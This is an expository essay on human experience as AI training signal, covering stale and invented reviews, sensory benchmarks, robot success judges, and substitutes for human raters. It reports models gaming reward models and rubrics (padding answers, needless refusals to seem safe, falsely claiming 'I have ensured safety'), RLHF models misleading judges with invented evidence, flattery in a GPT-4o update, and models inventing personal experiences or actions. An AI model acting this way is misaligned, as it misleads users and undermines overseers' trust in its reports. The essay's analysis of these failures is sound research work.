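Reviews are the main written evidence of what a restaurant is like, but they go out of date. A review describes one visit, and the cook may have left since. Hundreds of old reviews praising a noodle bar's broth can outweigh three recent complaints, especially if a model learned from the old reviews in pretraining without their dates. An assistant that retrieves reviews when someone asks can give more weight to recent ones, but only if people are still writing them.

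Chen and colleagues warn of a loop in which a restaurant that models don't recommend gets fewer visitors, then fewer reviews, and so becomes even less likely to be recommended later. They didn't observe this over time, but review counts already predict which places the models recommend. The models also leave out many of the same restaurants, so an owner may not benefit much if customers switch to a different assistant.

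Machine-written reviews would cause a different problem from stale ones, because they don't describe a visit anyone ever made. If models respond mainly to how much people write about a place, as the audit suggests, an owner could gain visibility by posting many invented reviews online, even lukewarm ones. This is a guess based on a correlation, and the audit didn't test it. The Weldborough article shows that one page of invented text on a real business's site can be enough to send people to the wrong place.

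Errors can enter the records of such incidents too. Tescan's headline refers to hundreds of people in Jurilovca, which is consistent with a little over ten coaches. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number at thousands in its summary. The entry labels the summary as AI-generated, but a copy of the text used to train a later model may not include the label.

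A review site can reduce the problem by accepting reviews only from people with a booking or a receipt and by showing the date of the visit. This would confirm that somebody ate there and when, but the customer could still have asked a chatbot to write the review.

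## Bodily and first-hand experience

A review of a noodle bar is worth reading because the writer ate there. An answer to "What does swimming in cold water feel like?" depends even more on the writer's experience, because a reviewer can look up the menu, but the only source for this answer is what swimmers felt. "Experience" can mean several things, and a machine could have one kind without the others. It might predict what swimmers say about cold water, be able to swim, or describe a swim as its own.

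| | Example | What could teach it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people say | Listing the sensations that winter swimmers report | Swimmers' accounts, people's ratings | Accounts or ratings the model hasn't seen |
| Having a bodily skill | Swimming a length | Demonstrations and practice with a body | A clock, a sensor or an observer |
| Reporting an experience as one's own | "I gasped when I got in" | First-person writing, which teaches only the wording | Records of what the speaker did, though no agreed test shows what a machine feels |

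### How much text reveals about the senses

Psychologists have asked thousands of people questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four models in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The questions covered about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions: six for the senses, five for movements of different body parts, and seven for other qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is.

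They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with one another. The table gives the difference, measured in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with a person as well as another person would, and a negative number means it agreed better.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text only) | Gemini (text and images) |
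|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Hand or arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Foot or leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Mouth or throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |
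| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| Head | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

GPT-4 was statistically as close to people as people were to each other on four of the six senses, two of the five kinds of movement and all seven other qualities. None of the other three models did this for any sense or movement. The standard is fairly easy to meet, because individuals often disagree. When Xu and colleagues compared how whole sets of words related to one another, even GPT-4 matched people much less well on movement than on the senses. They suggest that this is because people write less about movement, or because understanding it depends more on having a body.

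GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that training on images helped, but the models also differed in other ways. By the measure in the table, however, the biggest improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was in taste, which people hardly associate with sight. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-4o, a later model built to handle images and sound.

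An earlier study had more encouraging results for learning from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) described pairs of colours, sounds and tastes to GPT models, using computer colour codes for the colours, and asked how similar each pair was. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin. For pitch and consonants, the model matched people about as well as two groups of people matched each other. It couldn't have memorised those answers, because the human data were new. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

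GPT-4's lead over the older models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues credit richer text rather than images. Their results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because pitch and colour have numerical scales, and books on music and design explain how the values relate. There is no such literature on how much people use their torso when they deal with flowers. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that language may already contain a good deal of sensory information, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of words from that of the senses.

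Smell is a harder case because people have fewer words for it. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,010 questions with answers from laboratory data and human judgements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 per cent. Models scored about 7 points higher on average when the question gave a chemical's name instead of its structure, which suggests that they mostly recalled what people had written about the chemical. Longer reasoning never added more than about 2 points. When models compared mixtures, they seemed to count shared molecules, and their accuracy fell almost to zero on mixtures that smell alike but have few molecules in common.

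These results make it risky to use a model instead of people to judge smells. Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) did so in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* because human data on complex smells are scarce. They had Llama 3.1 8B describe the smell of about 1,200 foods and drinks, then trained a program to predict from the chemicals in two foods how similar their descriptions would be. For foods it hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at about 0.55 with the similarities between Llama's descriptions. But this only shows that chemistry helps predict what Llama writes. In a better test, they compared what the program had learned about single molecules with labels from people, and found partial agreement.

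### Teaching a model with human ratings

Human labels help with prediction. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. For words outside that set, the correlation between the model's arrangement of concepts and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577, so much of what the model learned carried over between languages.

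The labels worked because the model had to predict people's ratings, and the labels were those ratings. A rater who has smelled flowers can report how much smell matters to the idea of a flower without looking anything up. The model improved less on taste, where its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.56. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so their taste ratings were close to zero and gave the model little to learn from. A version trained on sensory questions in another format hardly improved at giving ratings, so the model may have learned to fill in a particular questionnaire more than to describe sensations.

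Models also draw less on what they know about people's experiences when they aren't asked for it directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models gave more word associations than people do and mentioned feelings less often. Across 293 words, no model's answers had a correlation with people's answers above 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate words for emotion, taste and other qualities, the best model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, not far below the 0.87 expected between people.

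Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the lists. Prompting may help a little. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" what it describes makes its internal representations more like those of models trained on images or sound. But rewording the instructions didn't close the gap that Chlapanis and colleagues found. Models without later training as assistants were somewhat closer to people, which suggests that this training may be part of the cause. A chatbot that has learned not to talk about feelings might mention them less in general, though the experiment didn't test this.

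A model can probably predict much of what swimmers write about cold water, and a developer can test this on accounts the model hasn't seen. The model will do worse on anything that swimmers rarely put into words.

### What people leave out

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that the same problem affects thinking. Their term refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone, such as noticing one's own mistakes or changing an approach that isn't working. Text records the results of these processes but very little of how they happen. For example, a sudden insight happens once, in private, and the person writes down only the conclusion.

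In an example from Mineault and colleagues, several leading models tried to build a web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included illegal positions, and Claude Code didn't check them with the chess software it had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues want developers to train models on data that reveal more of the thought process, including eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity measured alongside behaviour. They point out that the large brain-imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. A simpler explanation for that pattern could be that abilities that are easy to measure are easier both to study and to train.

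The chess example also isn't the best support for Mineault and colleagues' case, because a program can recognise an illegal position, so a developer could penalise the mistake without any new human data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its work in much this way, even though written solutions often omit this step. Mineault and colleagues expect that newer models may have fixed the chess failure.

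The argument is stronger when people leave parts of an experience unrecorded and no checker can make up for the gap. A swimmer might write "freezing but lovely" and leave out what happened to their breathing, their fingers and their sense of time. No program can determine which of these a model's description should have mentioned. Researchers could give models more to learn from by asking swimmers to describe each sensation as it happens, but they would still need people to swim in cold water.

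### Skills that a robot can practise

A robot can learn a bodily skill by trial and error if a person or program can detect success. Models improve at mathematics in the same way, but each of the robot's attempts takes real time. Someone may also have to reset the scene between attempts, for example by putting a cup back on the table.

Developers can reduce the amount of real-world practice a robot needs by letting it practise in a world model, a program that predicts the effects of the robot's movements. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from such a model to train a robot that had first learned four tasks from examples. In tests on real robots, its average success rate rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. On a task with a cup it rose from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent, and on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, from 23.3 to 48.9 per cent. The tests on real robots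 matter because the feedback in training was a prediction, and a robot could learn actions that work only in the world model.

*π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a robot system that learned from its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The system also learned a good deal from people, through demonstrations and from experts who took control when an attempt was going wrong.

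Detecting success is often the difficult part. Watching every attempt takes people a long time, so developers increasingly show a recording to a model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5.

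The judges did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved, but badly when it depended on contact, for example when a peg stopped just short of its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to declare success. More reasoning didn't correct this bias, but cropping the picture to the relevant part improved the best judge by a little over 2 points.

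A judge's bias towards success is a serious problem for training. Suppose a judge correctly labels 85 per cent of successes and 69 per cent of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and the robot succeeds in 220 of 1,000 attempts. The judge will reward 187 of the successes and about 242 of the 780 failures, so more than half of the rewarded attempts will be failures.

Better sensors could help, because a force sensor can register contact that a camera misses. Bodily skill is therefore checkable to the extent that sensors can measure it. Passing the check establishes only the skill. A robot's success rate at making good espresso, for example, is no evidence about whether it experiences the taste of coffee.

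### Invented lives

In 2024 Meta's assistant joined a discussion among New York parents on Facebook and wrote that it had a child in one of the city's school programmes. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same assistant on an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". The paper also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which wrote that it had watched developers through their webcams a few times, and Google's Gemini, which wrote, "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how something tastes.) In 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop.

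DeVrio and colleagues gathered 395 cases that someone had described as human-like or harmful. The cases show how varied such claims are and that they need different kinds of evidence, but a collection selected this way can't show how common the claims are.

Several of the claims are factually false. Meta's assistant has no child and owns no air conditioner, and o3 had no laptop. Microsoft's records could settle whether Bing Chat could reach anyone's webcam. These are the same kind of fabrication as the flats and hobbies that models invent for users, except that here the model invents details about itself.

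The sentence about pizza makes two claims. Gemini has never eaten pizza, so it can't have experienced eating it. Philosophers and scientists disagree on the separate question of whether a language model could have experiences at all. Some of the other cases concern only that question. For example, Bing Chat wrote that it feared Microsoft would take it offline, and a Claude model defended the authenticity of its "inner experience".

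The wording of such claims is weak evidence either way. Models learn from text by people, who often write about their fears and feelings, so a model could produce these sentences whether or not it felt anything. A model that has learned to deny having feelings would also do so whether or not it had them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating a system's observable behavior from claims about the capacities behind it, and assessing each capacity on its own.

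The false biographies are easier to explain. When a parent asks a group whether anyone has experience of a school, people usually reply with a personal story, so a model that predicts text will tend to write one. Human-written training answers could teach the same habit. A parent's true statement, such as "My daughter loved it there", becomes false when a model repeats it. Scoring that rewards guessing may add to the problem, since an invented experience can look more helpful than admitting to having none.

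An invented experience can also mislead people more than an ordinary error, because readers give weight to testimony. Someone deciding whether to swim in January might trust a chatbot that says "I was fine after ten minutes", although it has never swum. The chatbot would be more honest if it said "Many winter swimmers report gasping at first", which readers can check against swimmers' accounts.

Claims about actions are often checkable too. Developers keep logs of the tools a model uses, and a program could compare "I ran the tests" with the log and withhold the reward if no tests had run. The same check would work for o3's claim about a laptop, just as inspecting a database reveals that a claimed booking was never made. Such logs don't record feelings, or at least not in a form that researchers agree how to read.

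### Rules against claiming a body or a past

Developers also try to prevent these claims with written rules. DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, is an early example. DeVrio and colleagues summarise four of its rules: it should not claim to be human, to have a body, to have relationships, or to have opinions and emotions. DeepMind asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judge whether it had. DeepMind then trained a reward model on those judgements and used it to provide part of Sparrow's reward. After this training, people trying to trick Sparrow could still get it to break a rule about 8 per cent of the time.

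Human raters are well suited to judging whether a reply claims a body. They only have to read the reply, and since a chatbot has no body, they don't need to research whether the claim is true. They do need to consider the context, because "my daughter" may be right if a user asks for a short story or a draft of their own email. DeVrio and colleagues also warn that the boundaries are hard to draw, because all language is human to some extent. Even an ordinary phrase like "I understand that you're concerned" can suggest a mind behind the words.

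More recent guidelines treat claims about feelings differently from claims about having a personal past. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, told them not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience, and to acknowledge, if pressed, that the question is debated. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude requires it never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Sparrow's rules, by contrast, banned claims to have feelings just as they banned claims to have a body.

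Raters can enforce a rule against claiming to have a daughter, and this makes a model's replies more accurate. They can also enforce a rule that the model deny having feelings or leave the question open, but this only teaches it which answer to give. They could teach it to claim feelings just as easily, and they couldn't tell from the replies which answer was true.

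## Human judgement as a training signal, and attempts to replace it

Most of the human judgement used to train chatbots consists of choices between two answers. Developers used such choices before checkers became popular, and they still do. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training as one of three standard methods after pretraining, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a checker. Preference training also has an advantage over a checker in conversation, where Yin and colleagues found that models trained with a reward model did far better. But raters cost money, disagree with one another and often can't tell whether an answer is true. Researchers have therefore tried to replace raters, though most replacements still get their information from people in some other way.

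### From a choice to a reward

A choice isn't a number, so developers need a way to turn many choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

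If an answer recommending the noodle bar has a score of 1.2 and one recommending the pizzeria has 0.4, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, so about 69 raters in 100 should choose it. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

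The reward model, which estimates these scores, is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the reward model had given that choice. In the example, the strength is 0.31 for a vote for the noodle bar and 0.69 for a vote for the pizzeria, so an unexpected vote has a larger effect.

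The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from a reference copy, π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Averaging over tastes

The raters who compared answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If every rater picks the more popular answer with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.73 when *q* is about 0.84. Under that assumption, even a perfect reward model would mispredict about one in six of the raters' choices. Specialists disagree too. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement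 between reviewers among the well-known problems of scientific peer review.

Averaging over many raters removes most of the disagreement that comes from carelessness, but it also loses information about differences of taste that a recommender needs. If 60 raters in 100 prefer an answer that suggests a quiet restaurant and 40 prefer one that suggests a lively place, the quiet answer's reward score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 raters barely cared or the two groups each felt strongly. A reward model can't distinguish these cases unless it has information about the raters.

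Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. If a model starts out giving both answers equally often, the exact solution to the objective above gives the quiet answer odds of e^((r_A − r_B)/τ), or 1.5^(1/τ). With τ = 1, the model suggests the quiet restaurant 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With τ = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the restaurant that 40 per cent of raters preferred appears in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. Adding more raters wouldn't change this. Telling both the rater and the model what the diner likes would help, because the rater would then judge whether the answer fits a stated taste.

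### When a wrong answer looks right

A rater who has never visited the noodle bar can judge only how plausible an answer looks. One answer might give the correct closing time, and another a false time with a lovely description of the broth. If 65 of 100 raters preferred the second, a reward model fitted to their choices would score the false answer about 0.62 higher. Another 10,000 ratings would measure that preference more precisely without correcting the mistake. In a 2024 passage that Willison reposted, Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that a model soon learns to game it.

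In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether answers from before and after RLHF were correct. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people accept more wrong answers, raising their false-positive rate by 24.1 per cent on questions about long passages and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read. The models are now old and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the same thing could happen with any model whose wrong answers look right in the time a rater has.

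A similar problem affected a public product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

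The problem arose because people tend to like being agreed with. It didn't come from strangers guessing at somebody else's taste, since the users gave these ratings themselves.

### Paying people who know the subject

Developers can hire specialists instead of general raters. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria. In the 2026 text-to-SQL project, experts repaired faulty questions and reference queries. In both cases the experts wrote down what counts as a right answer, and software could then apply their work to any number of attempts. This uses scarce expertise better than asking a physician to pick the better answer in thousands of pairs.

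In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to measure how much human direction adds when an AI agent creates tests for other AI agents. When the agent chose the subject itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100, so the test was too easy to be much use. In another run, a person told the agent in one sentence to test whether a model can judge if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on that test. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, it scored 65.9.

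The experiments were small, with ten tasks per test. The specification and the sources were also introduced together, so either could explain the last drop. Still, one sentence about the goal helped much less than a detailed account of how to test for it, and writing that account takes someone who knows the field.

### Rubrics

The proposed replacements for raters differ in how they calculate the reward and in what they need from people:

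| Replacement | What produces the reward | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A model marks the answer against written criteria | The criteria, or reference answers behind them |
| Learned critic | A model tries to tell an expert's answer from the trained model's | Expert answers |
| Cross-model entropy | The probability that a second model gives to the text | The writing and feedback that trained the second model |
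| Hidden-fact game | Players guess a fact that the program has hidden | Source documents and the rules of the game |
| Consequences | A measurement or report after someone acts | The goal, and often the report |

A rubric breaks the question "Which answer is better?" into smaller ones. A model marks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s_k is the answer's score on criterion *k* and w_k is that criterion's weight. For the restaurant question, a developer might give 0.5 for naming a place that is open tonight, 0.3 for keeping to the diner's budget and 0.2 for explaining the choice. An answer that names a real, open and affordable restaurant without explaining the choice scores 0.8. An answer that invents a restaurant and explains the choice well should score 0.2, but a judge without access to records may accept the invented hours and prices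 and give it 1.0.

Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such scores for training in medicine and science. It reports that its best version scored 0.319 on a set of HealthBench questions, compared with 0.249 for a model whose judge had given each answer a single overall mark. Scale AI sells human labelling, so it has an interest in the result. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, which gives an advantage to a model trained on them.

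*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used checklists for requests with several requirements. A model supplied all the rewards, yet scores rose by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark. Averaging over checklist items evens out some of the judge's mistakes but also gives partial credit to incomplete answers. When the model marked its own work, it became too lenient and its rewards rose without a matching improvement, so the method needed extra safeguards.

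Vague criteria are easy to exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes models that pad an answer to seem complete, refuse reasonable requests to seem safe, or write "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. It also cites a study in which rubric scores agreed only moderately with people's, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, the two sets of scores would put a pair of answers in the same order about two times in three.

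More specific criteria are harder to exploit. In one system that Shan and Shao describe, criteria went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to ones such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The second is effectively an answer key, so somebody has to work out the answer before a judge can use that criterion.

Criteria such as creativity can't be turned into answer keys this way. Shan and Shao report that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, use creativity and expressiveness as criteria for chat data. The reward then depends on what the judging model rates as creative or expressive.

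### Model judges that prefer machine writing

Model judges have well-documented biases. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they may favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because they wrote it themselves, and that they struggle to mark questions they can't answer.

More worryingly, a study by Li and colleagues at Meta, first published in September 2026, found that model judges preferred machine-written sections of papers to the originals in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers removed one section from each of a set of good computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge, and the judge saw each pair of sections in both orders. When GPT-5.6 first generated a rubric for each section, the machine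 version scored higher every time.

This is partly because the rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention. An introduction that squeezed in the whole paper therefore scored well, while one that left out details on purpose lost marks. Training against such a judge would teach a model to write more crowded introductions.

The experiment treats the published section as the better one, which is reasonable for good papers but may not always be true. No human readers compared the originals with the replacements.

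To fix the judges, Li and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the machine's. On papers held out from this process, the experts' sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model against the new rubrics, looked for criteria on which it still fell short of the experts, trained it again and produced a third set of rubrics for testing.

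This requires no new ratings, because the human information comes from existing expert writing. But the rubrics are built on the assumption that the expert's version is better, so they could reward any consistent difference between the two versions, even one unrelated to quality. One result suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent. Human authors led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers and by 0.37 on poorly written ones.

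Li and colleagues gave each model the lowest of its three rubric scores, on a scale where the human expert's original gets 10. The trained model scored 9.6, up from 8.1 and slightly above the best frontier model. On the second set of rubrics alone, however, eight of the ten models tested, including Qwen before any of this training, still scored higher than the experts' originals.

Results varied on other kinds of writing. The Qwen model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for continuing stories but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for writing Wikipedia sections, where GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The Qwen model's average sentence in the stories also grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Using a small program to reward the model for matching the originals' sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. So a program can check some features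 of style even in fiction, including some that a model judge misses.

The human evidence for the repair consists of 38 blind judgements, in which the researchers who developed the method compared the trained model's writing with the untrained Qwen model's. They preferred the trained model's sections 16 times to 2 when they read versions of their own papers, and its stories 19 times to 1. These margins are far too large to be luck, but the researchers were judging their own method, and they did not compare the trained model's writing with the expert's text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Jason Weston, as posting "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", where "slop" means fluent but poor machine writing. The judgements show only that the training improved one model.

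In a second experiment in the same paper, selecting training data with a model judge worked less well than selecting it by running code. Li and colleagues generated practice conversations about coding for a 4-billion-parameter model and ran the code to decide which ones to keep. Training on these raised the model's average on three coding tests from 21.0 to 34.0. When a model judge chose the conversations instead, the average reached only 25.0.

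Machine judgement isn't always worse than an expert's, though. King and Worthington compared AI reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct. Given Meta's findings, an AI judge's preference for the AI reviews would be weak evidence, but *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred them in the large majority of cases.

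Earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite were less consistent. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Reviewing also suits a language model because much of the evidence is in the manuscript. An editor can check a doubtful criticism against the text, whereas a restaurant recommendation doesn't come with the evidence needed to check it.

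### Learning to pass for an expert

If good examples exist, a model can learn from them without anyone writing criteria. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model as both writer and critic. The writer answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the writer gets 1 if the critic picks its answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, each gets a smaller reward.

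The option of a tie matters most when the method has worked well enough that the writer is as good as the expert. A critic forced to choose would then be guessing, and the writer's rewards would be random.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 13.7 points more accurate than the best alternative trained without a checker, and nearly as accurate as a model trained with one. On a broader set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's advantage was 8.2 points. In poetry writing, its win rate against experts' poems was also 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's, as judged by GPT-5. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

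People supply the expert answers, which are plentiful for many subjects. Cai and colleagues mention popular answers on question-and-answer sites. In mathematics, imitating experts leads the model towards correct answers because the critic can work through the problem and use any error to distinguish the model's answer from the expert's. But if an expert recommends one restaurant and the model invents another, a critic without records may be unable to tell which is real. The model could learn to write like a long-time resident without learning anything about the area's restaurants. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts carries the same danger.

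### Rewarding unsurprising text

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, do without expert answers as well. They reward a model when a second model finds its text unsurprising. The reward for each token is

log π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the second model, π_φ, gives to the token y_t after the question *x* and the text so far. Using a different model has an advantage over majority voting, because the second model may not share the first one's mistakes.

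Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters won 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons with their earlier versions, with two models as judges. Gorbett and Shirazi write that the method matched training on preference comparisons, but their model did slightly worse, winning 44.0 per cent of comparisons with a version trained that way.

In a control experiment, the second model had random weights, so it had learned nothing. The trained model still won 55.8 per cent of comparisons with its earlier version. With the best real second model, it won 70.0 per cent, so more than a quarter of the gain over 50 per cent didn't depend on what the second model had learned.

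For common knowledge, the unsurprising answer is often the right one. The model trained this way translated "good evening" into French as "bonsoir", while the one trained on preferences answered "bonjour". Local facts are less predictable. Suppose the second model gives a 40 per cent chance that a noodle bar closes on Mondays and a 5 per cent chance that it closes on Thursdays. "Mondays" then gets a reward of log 0.4 = −0.9 and "Thursdays" gets log 0.05 = −3.0, whichever is true. If the bar actually closes on Thursdays, training would push the model towards the wrong day. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that their reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct.

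### Hiding a fact in the task

In the 2024 passage about vibe checks, Karpathy also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers an ingenious answer. It turns the task into a game with a secret that the program has access to.

Five players, all run by the model in training, summarise the same government report. Four see the whole report, and the fifth, the "spy", sees a copy with a fifth of the text blanked out. Each player then reads all five summaries and votes for the one that seems to come from the incomplete copy. The program assigned the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong. The summaries earn rewards according to the votes:

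spy: −β(m_s − m̄)

other player *j*: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

m_s is the number of votes for the spy, m_j is the number for player *j*, and m̄ is the average number for the four players who saw the whole report. β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and another player, who wrote a careless summary, gets two. Then m̄ is 0.5, the spy's reward is −2.5, the careless player's is −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. A player can therefore lose reward for a poor summary even after seeing the whole report.

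Only the votes can be checked against a known answer. The reward for a summary still depends on the opinions of other players, so a model is again the judge, although it has trained on a question with a known answer. In 100 games for each kind of task, GPT-4o also tended to give lower ranks to summaries and stories that had received more votes.

The human evidence here is stronger than Meta's. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories written for 400 prompts. On one of the two sets of prompts, they ranked the game-trained model's stories above those of the original Qwen3-4B in 80.0 per cent of comparisons, and above those of a version trained with Absolute Zero in 74.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues also compared the game with training on rubrics marked by GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, the game-trained model won 48 to 49 per cent of comparisons, a near tie, and training with the game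 avoided about $900 in judging costs.

The game has to resemble the task. A version that played with mathematical texts became worse at writing stories and summaries, and GPT-4o preferred its stories to the original model's only 40.9 per cent of the time.

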